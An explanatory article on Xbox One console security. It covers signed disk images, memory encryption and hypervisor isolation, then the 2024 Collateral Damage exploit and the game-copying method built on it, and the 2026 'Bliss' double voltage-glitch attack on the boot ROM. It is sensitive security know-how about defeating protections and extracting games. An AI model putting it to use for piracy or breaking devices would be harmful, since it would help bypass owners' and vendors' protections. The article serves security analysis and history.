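When the Host OS starts, the console has checked its start-up code but has not yet read most of the software it will use. The menus, apps and games are on storage that the owner can remove, copy and edit. Copying was relatively easy. According to ConsoleMods Wiki's *Xbox One:Scene History*, hobbyists copied the first Xbox One game in November 2013, the month the console went on sale, and the contents of its flash memory nine days later.

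Copies of the console's hard drive were much harder to interpret than to make. Moore, Baggili and colleagues examined the drive to see what evidence police could recover, and found that encryption and unfamiliar file types hid most of what they were looking for.

### Signed disk images

The Xbox One keeps its system software and games in Xbox Virtual Drives, or XVDs, which are virtual disks stored as files. When the console mounts, or opens, an XVD, the contents appear as an ordinary Windows file system. Games use a slight variant with much the same protection.

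Microsoft signs every XVD, but an ordinary signature would be impractical for a large game because the console would have to read and hash the whole file before the game could start. Xbox One Research's *Xbox Virtual Drive* describes how Microsoft avoided this with a hash tree. Microsoft divides the data into blocks and hashes each one, then packs those hashes into new blocks and hashes these in turn, until a single block of hashes remains. The hash of that last block goes into the file's header, which Microsoft signs. If an owner changes one byte of the game, the block containing it no longer matches its stored hash. Correcting that hash causes a mismatch one level up, and so on up to the header, which only Microsoft can sign.

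Each hash in the tree usually takes 24 bytes, so a 4-kilobyte block holds 170 hashes. A 50-gigabyte game fills about 12 million blocks of that size. Above them are roughly 72,000 blocks of hashes, then 423, then 3, then 1. To check any one block of the game, the console hashes that block and the four above it. It reads only 20 kilobytes instead of 50 gigabytes, so it can check each piece of a game as it loads.

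The data is also encrypted with AES-XTS, a standard method for encrypting disks. How each block is encrypted depends on its position as well as the key, so if an owner moves an encrypted block elsewhere in the file, it decrypts to garbage. The hashes cover the encrypted data, so the console can reject an altered block before decrypting it.

Each system image has its own content key, which is stored in encrypted form in the header. The key that decrypts it seems to be the same for all retail consoles. According to Xbox One Research, the Host OS appears to send the header to the security processor, get the content key back, and do the rest of the decryption itself. The content key for a game comes from Xbox Live or the game disc and also seems to be encrypted. Hobbyists inferred much of this from the outside, and parts of it may be wrong.

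The system images are read-only. 3mdeb reports from Chen's talk that the console keeps anything it needs to change in separate partitions, which start out empty. A system update replaces an existing image with a complete new one that has its own signature. Every start from power-off therefore returns the system software to a state that Microsoft approved, and anyone who altered the running system has to alter it again. Xbox One Research's FAQ adds that the console builds the Windows registry, a settings database, afresh in memory. Malware on a PC often installs itself in the registry to survive a restart.

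Microsoft can't protect saved games in the same way, because the console creates them itself and has no private key to sign them with. In June 2017 a hobbyist called Xenomega published a way to take saved games off the console, edit them and put them back, according to ConsoleMods Wiki. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw a month earlier.

### Encrypted memory

The memory chips are outside the SoC. If the console stored decrypted games in them, an owner could record a game as it travelled from the SoC to memory, which would make the disk encryption pointless.

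The Xbox One therefore encrypts the game a second time. According to 3mdeb, the SoC decrypts the game, then re-encrypts it with a different key before storing it in memory. When the processor needs part of the game, the SoC fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it on the die, so someone watching the connections sees only encrypted data in both directions. Because the keys differ, someone who recovered the memory key still couldn't decrypt the files on the disk.

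In *Azure’s Hardware Security Feature Takes Cues from Xbox One* (Branscombe, 2020), Microsoft's Dave Weston said the console uses hardware memory encryption throughout. He called it very similar to Azure Confidential Computing, a Microsoft cloud service that processes customers' data without exposing it to whoever runs the servers.

In CRN's *AMD's Xbox, PlayStation Work Led To A Big Security Feature In EPYC*, AMD executive Forrest Norrod said the chips AMD made for the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had 16 keys for what he called cryptographic isolation. He didn't explain how the consoles divide up the keys. AMD later used the idea in its server chips to isolate virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) from each other, and the Xbox One may use its keys in a similar way.

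Norrod considered these keys one of the main reasons nobody had hacked the consoles. He probably overstated their importance, since the PlayStation 4 has the same feature and owners have jailbroken it.

### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Encryption mainly provides secrecy, so an attacker can't read the data. It doesn't necessarily provide integrity, which means that an attacker can't change the data without the console detecting it, or freshness, which means that the console always gets the latest version of the data rather than an older genuine one. *Memory protection challenges*, a paper on attacks against encrypted memory, warns that relying on encryption alone is risky.

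Suppose a game keeps a balance of 500 coins in memory. The console's owner has attached equipment to the memory chips and records the encrypted balance without being able to read it. The owner then spends all the coins, and the game overwrites the balance with an encrypted zero. The owner can restore the 500 coins without the key by writing the recorded value back to the same location, because the SoC will decrypt it correctly.

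A simple integrity check may not catch this. The SoC could compute a tag, a short value that depends on the data and a secret key, and store it in memory next to the data. An owner couldn't produce a matching tag for altered data, but could restore old data with its old tag, and the two would match. To detect the replay, the SoC has to keep something on the die that changes with every write, such as a counter or the top hash of a tree covering the whole memory.

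That takes extra work each time the processor writes to memory. Intel accepted this overhead in SGX, a feature that sets aside protected areas of memory for sensitive programs. An Intel vice president told Branscombe that SGX's encryption engine helps protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and freshness" of traffic to a chosen range of memory. Public accounts of the Xbox One mention only encryption. Norrod told CRN that the console version couldn't slow games down, which makes it more likely that the designers left out integrity and freshness protection for most of the memory, but this is a guess.

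The public evidence supports the following:

| Data | Secrecy | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | Yes | Yes | Yes, from eFuses, once an update is installed |
| System images | Yes | Yes | Probably, through the start-up code |
| Games | Yes | Yes | Not from the XVD format |
| Saved games and temporary files | At least partly | Unclear | No evidence |
| Memory | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |

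The protection may exist despite the lack of evidence for it. Even if it doesn't, an owner who wants to exploit the gap in memory has to attach equipment to very fast connections on each console, and changing encrypted data without the key usually produces garbage. Such an attack would have a high cost per console, as Microsoft intended.

The lack of a freshness check for games matters more. An old XVD's signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the game. Anti-rollback can keep an owner from returning to older system software, but a flawed game the owner already has still passes every check unless Microsoft specifically blocks it.

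### Three operating systems

Microsoft had to assume that some games and apps would contain flaws, since outside studios write most of them. On the original Xbox, a flaw in one game could give an attacker control of the whole console. The Xbox One instead runs its software in separate virtual machines under a hypervisor, which Xbox One Research says derives from Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor for PCs and servers.

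The Host OS is the smallest of the three operating systems, at around 90 megabytes, and the most powerful. It deals directly with the hardware and the hypervisor, starts and stops the other two, and passes requests to the security processor. Owners never interact with it directly. It doesn't run games or a web browser, so an attacker has few ways in.

The System OS runs the menus, the store, all apps and some simpler games. It handles a lot of outside data and is the closest of the three to ordinary Windows. The other two use a separate version of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The System OS can ask the Host OS to start a game, but it isn't supposed to see inside the game or reach the hardware on its own.

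The Game OS runs one game. According to Xbox One Research's *Launching Game OS & Game Executables*, the console creates a new Game OS each time the owner launches a game, and a game's package can include its own copy of the Game OS. A game from 2014 can therefore keep running on the system it was written for, which is convenient for developers. It presumably also keeps that system's flaws, which Microsoft can tolerate only because the hypervisor confines them.

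These compartments have to communicate, and each point of contact is a possible weakness. When an owner selects a game, the System OS sends the Host OS a launch request with the game's name, its memory limit, the location of its image and other details. The Host OS starts the virtual machine. The new Game OS then contacts the System OS, mounts the game's XVD as read-only and launches the game. Xbox One Research found that the Host OS checks almost none of the details in the request before starting the virtual machine, as long as the request contains the location of at least one valid XVD. An attacker who controlled the System OS could therefore send false details about a game, but would still need a valid XVD to start the virtual machine.

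Each operating system also runs only signed programs. Xbox One Research's *Code Integrity* describes these rules as built into the hypervisor and enforced by the virtual machine images. An attacker who takes over an operating system may therefore still be unable to run arbitrary programs in it.

### The 2024 exploit

The 2024 exploit, Collateral Damage, started by running a script in Game Script, an app from Microsoft's store. A script in an app has very few privileges, so the exploit then used a flaw in the Windows kernel to get full control of the System OS.

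Emma Kirkpatrick had found the flaw in Windows for PCs. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft Windows NtQueryInformationToken Race Condition Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2024), she reported it to Microsoft in March 2024 through the hacking contest Pwn2Own, and the details came out in June, when Microsoft had a fix. The flaw was a race condition, in which an attacker changes data in the short time between two steps that should happen together. The System OS had inherited the same flaw.

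Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released the console exploit on 15 July. It worked on Xbox One and Series consoles running system software versions ending in 4478, 4908 or 4909. It needed no soldering or special equipment, so it cost almost nothing per console for anyone who already had the app and a vulnerable version. De Meo noted that it sometimes failed, causing the console to crash and restart.

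Microsoft patched the exploit in version 4910 and also blacklisted Game Script, Xbox One Research reported. An ordinary update could fix it because the exploit hadn't reached anything permanent. The Host OS, hypervisor, security processor and secure boot were all intact, and the console still started only Microsoft's software.

Even inside the System OS, the owner's control had limits. Members of Xbox One Research wanted to run PowerShell, a Microsoft command-line tool. The main program started because Microsoft had signed it, but the console refused to load the libraries it relied on from other developers, which Microsoft hadn't signed. The group got round this with another signed Microsoft tool, one that compiles and runs code it is given. Signature checks do little against a signed program whose purpose is to run other people's code, which is also why Game Script had been useful.

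Installing unofficial apps worked on the Xbox One after some changes to its settings. It failed on the Series consoles, possibly because they no longer accept a test key that works on the Xbox One.

### How researchers copied the games

When Collateral Damage came out, De Meo reported that it didn't allow piracy, but within four days there was a tool for copying decrypted games off the console. The tool combined control of the System OS with a separate flaw in *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* that let an edited saved game run the owner's code inside the Game OS.

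The System OS could move another game's package but couldn't decrypt it, while code inside *Vermintide* could read only what the console had mounted for that game. So the researchers used the System OS to put another game's package where *Vermintide* expected its temporary files, and loaded the other game's licence. The console mounted and decrypted the package, and the code inside *Vermintide* read out the files.

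The console decrypted the files because a running game had requested them, as it does during normal play, so nobody had to extract a key or break any encryption. Memory encryption made no difference because it protects against someone monitoring the memory connections from outside, and this code was running on the processor.

Xbox One Research reported that the original method worked only on the oldest of the three vulnerable versions. On the other two, the folder that should have held the second game's files was empty. The group suspected that the Host OS now let a Game OS mount only one game package at a time, but couldn't confirm it. In August it released another copying method, which worked on all three versions. Code inside *Vermintide* disconnected *Vermintide*'s own package, which didn't stop the game, and then mounted another game in its place. This fits the group's theory because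 only one package was mounted at a time.

The hypervisor kept the owner's code inside the Game OS, but the researchers didn't need to escape because they could load other games there. A game has to be readable in the Game OS where it runs, so to protect it, the Host OS would have to ensure that each Game OS opens only the game it was created for. The Host OS apparently didn't check this before the fix, and the first fix seems to have counted packages without checking which game they belonged to.

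In a Hacker News thread in March 2026, Brandt said that he and Kirkpatrick would probably not consider Collateral Damage a proper hack of the console, because it didn't compromise the Host OS. Neither of them had expected to reach readable game data with the access they had, and he credited Xbox One Research with getting it.

Brandt is right if the defences are judged by control of the machine. But Microsoft built them mainly to protect games, and they did considerably worse at that. Separating the operating systems kept an ordinary Windows flaw from becoming a permanent break, but it didn't keep the games secret. Someone may have copied an Xbox game two months before the public exploit. ConsoleMods Wiki lists a user called baw as having done so on 11 May, apparently in 2024.

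A console still wouldn't run these copies without a licence, but a PC doesn't check for one. In September 2024 a group of developers announced XWine1, software that translates Xbox One games to run on Windows. In *We're now one step closer to Xbox One emulation on PC*, Velocci (2024) reported that six games were fully playable, including *Limbo* and *Sonic Mania*, and that XWine1 could in theory work with any copied and decrypted game. The developers hadn't yet released it to the public. Microsoft's patch made it harder to copy more games but didn't affect files already taken off consoles.

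## The boot ROM's defences against glitches and the 2026 attack

Microsoft could repair the flaws behind Collateral Damage with an update, and it can repair any start-up stage from 1SP onward the same way. Its only remedy for a serious mistake in the boot ROM, on which every later check depends, would have been to make new chips.

### A small program with no known bugs

Microsoft kept the boot ROM small and simple. Semiconductor Engineering puts the whole ROM at about 64 kilobytes. At two to four bytes per instruction, its 19 kilobytes of executable code hold roughly 5,000 to 10,000 instructions, few enough for engineers to examine every one. According to Mike Hearn's summary of the 2026 talk, the program can do little more than turn on the memory and the memory protection unit and read the next stage from the flash. The CyberSec Guru adds that it runs straight through once, which leaves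 reviewers few paths to check.

Computer makers usually get this kind of code from the processor's manufacturer or a firmware supplier, but Hearn says Microsoft wrote its own. The code never leaked, so to get it somebody had to image the chip with a scanning electron microscope and translate the pictures into bits. Even after that, nobody has publicly reported a bug in it. Hearn says there are none, which is hard to know for certain, but the attack that eventually succeeded didn't use one.

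The Xbox 360's reset glitch had defeated even correct code, so Microsoft added defences in case the processor executed code incorrectly. According to Gaasedelen's abstract in Thinkst, Microsoft expected the boot ROM to withstand several targeted glitches from a persistent attacker.

### Hiding the right moment

A glitch has to hit the right instruction, so the attacker needs to know when the chip will reach it. Microsoft removed some of the easiest ways to control this timing. Slowing down the clock would make the instruction easier to hit, but The CyberSec Guru reports that an owner can't do this on the Xbox One.

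The boot ROM pauses at random so that an attacker who finds the right moment for a glitch once can't rely on the same timing at later starts. The CyberSec Guru counts 37 pauses, which take up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions that the processor executes in the boot ROM at each start. That total is far more than 10,000 because the program contains loops. Gaasedelen's abstract and Hearn both mention the pauses but don't give these figures.

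Suppose, as an illustration, that a pause lasts anywhere from 0 to 99 steps, with each length equally likely, and the attacker has to hit one particular step after it. Without the pause, a correctly timed glitch always hits that step. With it, the step can come at any of 100 moments, so the attacker has to pick one and hits the step only 1 time in 100. Even a well-timed glitch often does nothing useful. If it works 1% of the time, the attacker needs an average of 10,000 restarts instead of 100.

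Adding more pauses helps less than one might expect, because long and short ones tend to cancel out. Together, 37 pauses can last from 0 to 3,663 steps, but totals near the middle are much more common. An attacker who aims there hits the target about once in 440 attempts.

The pauses also count only while the attacker can't tell how long they lasted. If some signal reveals that the chip has reached a certain point, the attacker can start timing from there, and all the earlier pauses become irrelevant. In the same invented example:

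| Random pauses between the last visible signal and the target | Chance that a glitch lands on the target | Average restarts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | About 1 in 230 | 23,000 |
| 37 | About 1 in 440 | 44,000 |

Random delays therefore help only to the extent that an attacker can't tell how far the chip's start-up has progressed. Chips normally reveal this, because engineers need to find out where a faulty start-up stopped. Many chips output a short number, called a status code, at each step, and have debugging connections that let an engineer inspect the processor. Semiconductor Engineering reports that outsiders had access to neither on the Xbox One's security processor. The status codes were still in the boot ROM, but according to The CyberSec Guru, Microsoft had turned them off with eFuses.

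### Limiting what a fault can do

The other defences deal with glitches that do hit something. A glitch might, for example, change an instruction on its way from the ROM to the processor. Microsoft stored extra bits with the instructions so that the hardware could detect such changes. In the simplest version, one extra bit makes the total number of ones even. The instruction 1011 contains three ones, so its extra bit is 1. If any single bit flips, the total becomes odd and the hardware detects the error. The Xbox One uses error-correcting codes, which have several extra bits and can also repair some errors.

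A glitch can also make the processor skip an instruction that arrived intact. The boot ROM has 13 checkpoints to catch this, according to The CyberSec Guru, and updates a running hash at each one. Each value depends on the one before, much as in the measurement registers, so skipping a step makes every later value wrong. The console then halts and resets. This check would be pointless in an ordinary program because, as Hearn notes, the program's logic makes it impossible to skip a step.

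Microsoft also planned for a glitch that gave an attacker control of the processor. A small privileged part of the boot ROM runs the other tasks with fewer rights, a little like an operating system. The memory protection unit divides the security processor's memory into regions (12, according to The CyberSec Guru) and restricts each task to what it needs. An attacker who takes over the task that reads the flash should still be unable to reach the rest of the security processor.

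The two signatures on 1SP mainly guard against a mathematical advance, but they may also help against glitches. The Xbox 360 accepted unsigned code after a glitch disturbed one check. With two checks, an attacker would presumably have to disturb both during the same boot.

### Two glitches in one start

Gaasedelen began work on the boot ROM in early 2024 and had never glitched a chip before, according to The CyberSec Guru. He started by recording the power the chip used during start-up, and the random pauses showed up in the recordings. He then looked for a glitch that would make the chip easier to observe. Early in start-up, the boot ROM reads the setting that turns off the status codes. After hundreds of automated restarts, he got the processor to ignore this setting, and the codes came back. From then on he could see how far the program got after each glitch.

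Gaasedelen next targeted the moment when the boot ROM copies the header of 1SP, the block of data at the start of the file, from the flash. He could put any data in the header, because the owner can rewrite the flash and the boot ROM can't check data it hasn't read yet. A glitch during the copy could leave some of his data where the processor keeps the address of its next instruction. When this worked, the processor jumped to an address he had chosen.

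Gaasedelen now controlled the task that reads the flash, but the memory regions worked as Microsoft intended and blocked his access to the rest of the security processor.

Gaasedelen got round the memory regions with an earlier glitch in the same boot. The boot ROM sets up the regions one by one in a loop, and they take effect only when it then switches on the protection. The earlier glitch made the processor leave the loop early and skip the instruction that switches the protection on. With the regions inactive, the later glitch, during the copy, gave him control of the whole security processor. Semiconductor Engineering reports that this happened before the boot ROM had enforced any signature checks.

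Combining the two glitches was harder than finding each one separately. Turning off the memory protection changed the conditions for the second glitch, so Gaasedelen had to search for them again. The CyberSec Guru reports that this took millions of automated restarts and wore out several flash chips.

He called the combination Bliss and presented it at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. In a live demonstration, he read out all of the console's eFuses and decrypted later start-up stages. Bliss also gives an attacker control of everything that starts afterwards. No update can remove the flaw, but according to Kotaku, it affects only original Xbox One consoles.

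The Bliss attack can expose the secrets inside a console. TechSpot wrote that it could make private keys accessible, but these don't include the private key that Microsoft uses to sign software, because the console never contained it. Bliss therefore doesn't let anyone sign programs that an unmodified Xbox One would accept, whereas people could use the PlayStation 3's key to sign programs for unmodified PlayStation 3 consoles. The attack also has to succeed again each time the console starts, because it leaves the boot ROM unchanged.

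### How each defence did

Disabling the status codes failed completely as a defence. Microsoft had left the code that produces them in the ROM and relied on a setting to keep it off, so a single glitch could turn it back on. Removing the code would have prevented this, but Microsoft's engineers may have needed the status codes on development machines, and removal would have meant making a second version of the chip.

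The random delays made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Gaasedelen used power measurements and other signals from the chip as reliable reference points for his timing. This moved him up from the bottom row of the table above. The abstract describes these side channels as extremely faint, so Microsoft had evidently tried to suppress them, but suppressing them all would be very difficult because a working processor always draws power.

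The memory regions were probably the most effective defence. They meant the attack needed two glitches instead of one, and they forced Gaasedelen to repeat much of his search. But the memory was open until an instruction closed it, so skipping that instruction helped the attacker. If the memory had started closed and the chip had needed an instruction to open each region, the same glitch might only have made the start-up fail.

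Error-correcting codes protect an instruction only until it reaches the processor, so they can't help if the processor then mishandles it. This apparently happened at least once, since The CyberSec Guru describes the glitch that restored the status codes as a fault in how the processor decoded instructions. The codes may still have blocked other attacks that Gaasedelen would otherwise have found more easily.

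It is less clear why the checkpoints didn't catch the missing memory protection. The running hash may have recorded only which steps had run, not whether each one had finished, and the set-up of the memory regions did run but didn't finish. The checkpoints didn't catch the second glitch because they are part of the boot ROM's code, and after that glitch the processor was running Gaasedelen's code instead.

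The two signatures made no difference, because Gaasedelen had control before the boot ROM could enforce them. More signatures wouldn't have helped either. Detectors for sudden voltage drops might have helped, but according to The CyberSec Guru, Microsoft had enabled these only by the end of 2014.

### Ten thousand tries

Semiconductor Engineering puts each glitch's success rate at about 1%, even after an attacker has found the right settings. Both glitches must work in the same startup, so the combined chance is about 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Those odds would be good protection if the owner had only a few attempts.

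If each restart succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n restarts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If they all fail, the attacker has lost only time and can continue.

| Restarts | Chance of at least one success |
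|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 23,000 | 90% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

A cheap electronic circuit can restart the console, glitch it and check the result 46,000 times without supervision. According to The CyberSec Guru, Gaasedelen's set-up took between 1 and 30 minutes to succeed. Making 10,000 attempts in half an hour would require five to six restarts a second. That is plausible because both glitches come very early in start-up, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the rest.

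A four-digit PIN also gives a thief a 1 in 10,000 chance with each guess, but banks can rely on it because the card stops working after a few wrong guesses. A thief who gets three guesses has only a 0.03% chance. The Xbox One evidently has no such limit, since Gaasedelen restarted his consoles millions of times. When a checkpoint detects a fault, the console resets, which gives the attacker another attempt.

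Microsoft could have made the console count suspicious resets on its eFuses and permanently disable itself after, for example, 100. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker would then have about a 1% chance per console. But a failing power supply can also cause errors during start-up, so Microsoft would have disabled the consoles of customers who had done nothing wrong. An attacker might also glitch the instruction that records the reset.

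More layers would also help, as long as each one requires another glitch. Suppose 10,000 restarts take 15 minutes. Requiring a third glitch with a 1% success rate would raise the average wait to about 25 hours, and a fourth with the same rate would raise it to more than three months. Few owners would wait that long to start a game. Defences based on probability can therefore work against someone with unlimited attempts, but the odds of success must be far lower than 1 in 10,000.

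The odds of success can also improve after the attack is public, because the 1% figures come from one researcher using one set of equipment and aren't a fixed property of the chip. The CyberSec Guru suggests that other people could refine the attack until it works within seconds. At the same restart rate, roughly 1 attempt in 50 would then succeed.

### Finding the attack and repeating it

Gaasedelen took about two years to find the attack. Semiconductor Engineering puts each of his search campaigns at 100,000 to millions of restarts. The CyberSec Guru reports that he also used AI extensively to write emulators of the boot ROM and the parts around it, which let him simulate attacks before he tried them on real hardware. Semiconductor Engineering considers this kind of work far beyond most development teams.

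Someone who copies the attack can skip nearly all of that. Most of the wiring in Gaasedelen's photographs was for observing the chip, and The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack needs only inexpensive hobby electronics and some soldering. Hearn thought somebody could turn the attack into a modchip that works at every start, though the owner might have to wait a while each time. In the earlier inequality, F was very high but c could be low. If these accounts are right, the parts cost far less than the $600 Microsoft had set as its minimum.

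Replicating the attack takes time as well as parts. *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, Torus's account of the first replication attempt, describes several months of fairly continuous work after the recording of the talk came out in March 2026. That work reproduced only the first of Gaasedelen's three glitches, which restores the status codes. It doesn't give control of anything, and Torus hadn't yet attempted the two that do.

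Torus used cheap components that weren't well suited to the job, but had help from other people trying to reproduce the attack and from leaked circuit diagrams of the console that had been available for years. Even so, one problem with a noisy signal delayed the work by one or two weeks. The right moment for the glitch seemed to shift with temperature, so a modchip might have to adjust itself to each console and its surroundings.

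No complete public replication seems to have followed, and TechSpot described a modchip only as speculation. Until somebody designs one, each new person who tries the attack needs weeks or months of skilled work. A finished design would remove most of that work, as it did for the Xbox 360, where owners could buy a glitch chip and have a shop install it.

Gaasedelen says he didn't develop the attack for piracy and no longer plays video games. The CyberSec Guru lists repair and preservation as the attack's main uses. Microsoft paired each console's disc drive with its circuit board, so an owner can't simply replace a failed drive, and corrupted flash can leave a console unable to start. Someone who controls the console from boot can work around both problems, so even a slow and awkward attack may be worthwhile for an owner whose console is dead.

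## Later Xbox One models and the Series consoles

Microsoft strengthened the Xbox One against glitch attacks long before anyone publicly demonstrated one on the console. The CyberSec Guru reports that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on glitch monitors, circuits that detect a sudden change in the chip's supply voltage. In later chips, Microsoft also divided the security processor's work between two cores. Nearly everything publicly known about these changes comes from people who watched Gaasedelen's talk, so few details are available.

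### Glitch monitors

According to one viewer on Hacker News, Microsoft had not finished debugging the monitors in time for the early consoles and enabled them in later production runs. If so, the early chips already contained the monitoring circuits. That fits the abstract in Thinkst, which lists power irregularities among the things the boot ROM was supposed to detect.

It also raises a question about which consoles the 2026 attack affects. News reports such as TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describe the original Xbox One as vulnerable and the One S as unaffected. But Microsoft kept selling the original design until 2016, and several viewers of the talk thought the attack worked only on early units without the monitors. An original Xbox One made in 2015 may therefore resist it.

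A glitch works because transistors switch more slowly when the voltage drops. If a signal inside the processor arrives after the clock has ticked, the processor stores the wrong value. A monitor can detect a voltage drop in at least two ways. It can compare the supply with a reference voltage, or send a test signal through a chain of transistors and check that it arrives on time. The public accounts don't specify which kind Microsoft used. When a monitor detects a disturbance, it can reset the chip, and some security processors can also wipe their keys.

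The voltage monitor's sensitivity is hard to set because the voltage also dips in normal use, when a large part of the chip suddenly starts working. Suppose that ten million consoles start once a day and the monitor raises a false alarm once in a million starts. The ten false alarms a day would only make ten owners wait slightly longer if the console resets, but would destroy 3,650 working consoles in a year if it wipes its keys. A monitor that isn't fully debugged is therefore risky to switch on, and a reset is the safer response, even though it lets the attacker try again.

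Even with unlimited attempts, a good monitor would make a large difference. Gaasedelen's two glitches succeed together about once in 10,000 restarts, which takes roughly 15 minutes. Suppose a monitor catches some share of the glitches that would otherwise have worked:

| Share of working glitches the monitor catches | Average restarts needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 15 minutes |
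| 90% | 1 million | 25 hours |
| 99% | 100 million | About 3.5 months |

The waits grow quickly because the attacker has to get both glitches past the monitor in the same start.

The table is probably too optimistic about the monitor, because it treats missed glitches as random. A real monitor is more likely to miss certain glitches consistently, such as dips too short or too shallow for it to register. Someone who finds one of these that still disturbs the processor can use it every time. The monitor then makes the attack much harder to find but only slightly harder to repeat, and Microsoft needed attacks to be hard to repeat.

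### Two cores instead of one

In the 2013 model, one security processor handles everything from the first instruction onward. The CyberSec Guru says the newer chips in the One S, the One X and the Series consoles have a separate reset processor. The Hacker News viewer mentions only "revised consoles like the One X", so it is less certain that the One S has one.

Neither account explains how the two cores divide the work. Presumably the reset core initializes the hardware and then lets the security core, which holds the keys, start. An attacker who took over the reset core with a glitch would then still have to break the security core, unless the reset core could read the security core's memory or choose what code it runs.

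This arrangement limits the effect of a fault but doesn't detect it. A different two-core design, called lockstep, runs the same instructions on both cores and halts the chip if their results differ. In the comments on Hearn's summary of the talk, one person suggested running the second core a few steps behind the first, so that a voltage drop hits each core at a different instruction and is unlikely to cause the same error in both. Another replied that an attacker could glitch both processors, which is possible but would take two faults with matching effects instead of one. Nintendo reportedly uses lockstep in the Switch 2. Nobody in the discussion knew whether Microsoft uses it anywhere, and The CyberSec Guru's phrase "dual-core security" isn't evidence that it does.

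### Glitching the monitors themselves

According to The CyberSec Guru, Gaasedelen suspects that the newer protections are vulnerable because an attacker might be able to glitch the logic that evaluates the monitors. A commenter on Hacker News says Gaasedelen's reasoning is that software or an eFuse can disable the protection, so a glitch might disable it too.

This is speculation, but he had already done something similar by using a single glitch to override the setting that turns off the 2013 model's status codes. If the newer chips also read a setting that controls whether the monitors are on, or run an instruction that determines the response to an alarm, an attacker could try to glitch that step.

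Whether a glitch could disable the monitors depends on details that aren't public. If the monitors are off when the chip powers up and an instruction turns them on, they can't detect a glitch aimed at that instruction. If they are on from the start and can reset the chip directly, without waiting for software, a glitch meant to disable them would trigger them. The second design is clearly better, but engineers also need a way to turn off a monitor that misbehaves, and Gaasedelen has that kind of switch in mind.

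He hasn't tested the idea and, according to The CyberSec Guru, has no current plans to attack the newer hardware. The Hacker News discussion describes the current consoles as uninvestigated.

### No public break as of December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no known public attack on the secure boot of the One S, One X, Series X or Series S. In his October survey of console hacking, Barr treated Xbox jailbreaks as something that might come later. The Collateral Damage exploit worked on the Series consoles in 2024, but it reached only the System OS.

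That exploit also revealed one of the few differences outsiders have seen between the generations. On a Series console, unofficial apps appeared in the menu as normal but would not start, giving an error that usually means the package has been modified or corrupted. Xbox One Research suspected that the missing test key was the cause but hadn't traced the source of the error.

How much does the clean record tell us? It depends mostly on how many capable people have tried, and how many of them would have told anyone. Suppose a console is either fairly weak, so that a serious attempt succeeds half the time, or strong, so that one succeeds a tenth of the time. Suppose also that attackers publish four out of five successes. These numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence builds up:

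| Serious attempts | Chance of no public break if weak | Chance of no public break if strong | How strongly the record favours "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Not at all |
| 1 | 60% | 92% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 8% | 66% | 8.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 43% | 72 to 1 |

Secrecy weakens the evidence a lot. If attackers published only one success in five, five serious attempts without a public break would favour "strong" by just 1.5 to 1, the same ratio the table gives for a single attempt. People have reasons to keep a break private. A cheat seller would lose customers once Microsoft noticed, and a researcher may want to keep exploring.

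There may well have been almost no serious attempts to break the newer boot ROMs. No public account describes one, and the researcher best placed to try has chosen not to. Anyone who just wants to break an Xbox can now buy an easier model, and one commenter on Hacker News had paid $30 for a used Xbox One.

The 2013 model is a good reason for caution, because it also had a clean record until Gaasedelen broke it, even though its chip hadn't become any weaker. The Series consoles have been on sale for six years, so their record is shorter and probably reflects fewer attempts.

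Lack of documentation also protects the newer machines, at least for now. Gaasedelen's talk referred extensively to Tony Chen's public explanation of the Xbox One's security, and one commenter doubted that any equivalent talk exists for the Series consoles. However, secrecy mainly makes it harder to find an attack, and a finished attack is no harder to copy. The 2026 attack may have reduced that secrecy, because people can now read the older console's start-up code, and Microsoft may have reused parts of it in the newer ones.

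I think the hardware provides a stronger argument than the record alone. The monitors and the split address the kind of attack that worked on the 2013 model and should make it harder, though nobody outside Microsoft and AMD seems to know by how much.

### What new chips could and couldn't fix

Microsoft cannot change the boot ROM with an update, but it can change early start-up in a new chip. It can correct the ROM, add a second core alongside the first, or start the monitors before the first instruction runs.

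In principle, an update could also set an eFuse that turned on dormant monitors in an older console. There is no public sign that Microsoft did this. If the early circuits were unreliable, turning them on could have caused faults in working consoles, and an owner planning an attack could have refused the update.

Consoles sold before the hardware revision stay vulnerable for as long as they work. This also affects the newer models, because they play many of the same games. An attacker who wants to decrypt an Xbox One game doesn't need to break a Series X if a 2013 console can open the same disc. The revision protects the new console, but attackers may still be able to get any secrets it shares with the old one from the old one. Games that run only on the Series consoles don't have this problem.

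Microsoft can still treat 2013 models differently on its servers, but it can't take back what such a console has already received.

### Azure Sphere and Pluton

Microsoft reused the Xbox One's approach in products that face quite different attackers. Chen moved to Windows security in 2014, and the Pluton security processor for Windows is "a direct result of Tony's effort", according to his Microsoft staff profile. When Microsoft announced the processor in 2020, it traced the technology to both the Xbox and Azure Sphere, a system it had introduced in 2018 for small internet-connected devices such as appliances and industrial sensors. Azure Sphere combines a chip containing a Pluton security processor with an operating system and a cloud service that checks and updates the devices.

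The owner of a connected dishwasher gains little by breaking into it. The more likely attacker is a stranger on the internet who wants to take over a hundred thousand dishwashers at once and use them to attack something else. Once a software flaw is known, taking over each device requires almost no effort, so fast updates matter more than resistance to glitch attacks. Physical attacks matter mainly if the devices share a secret.

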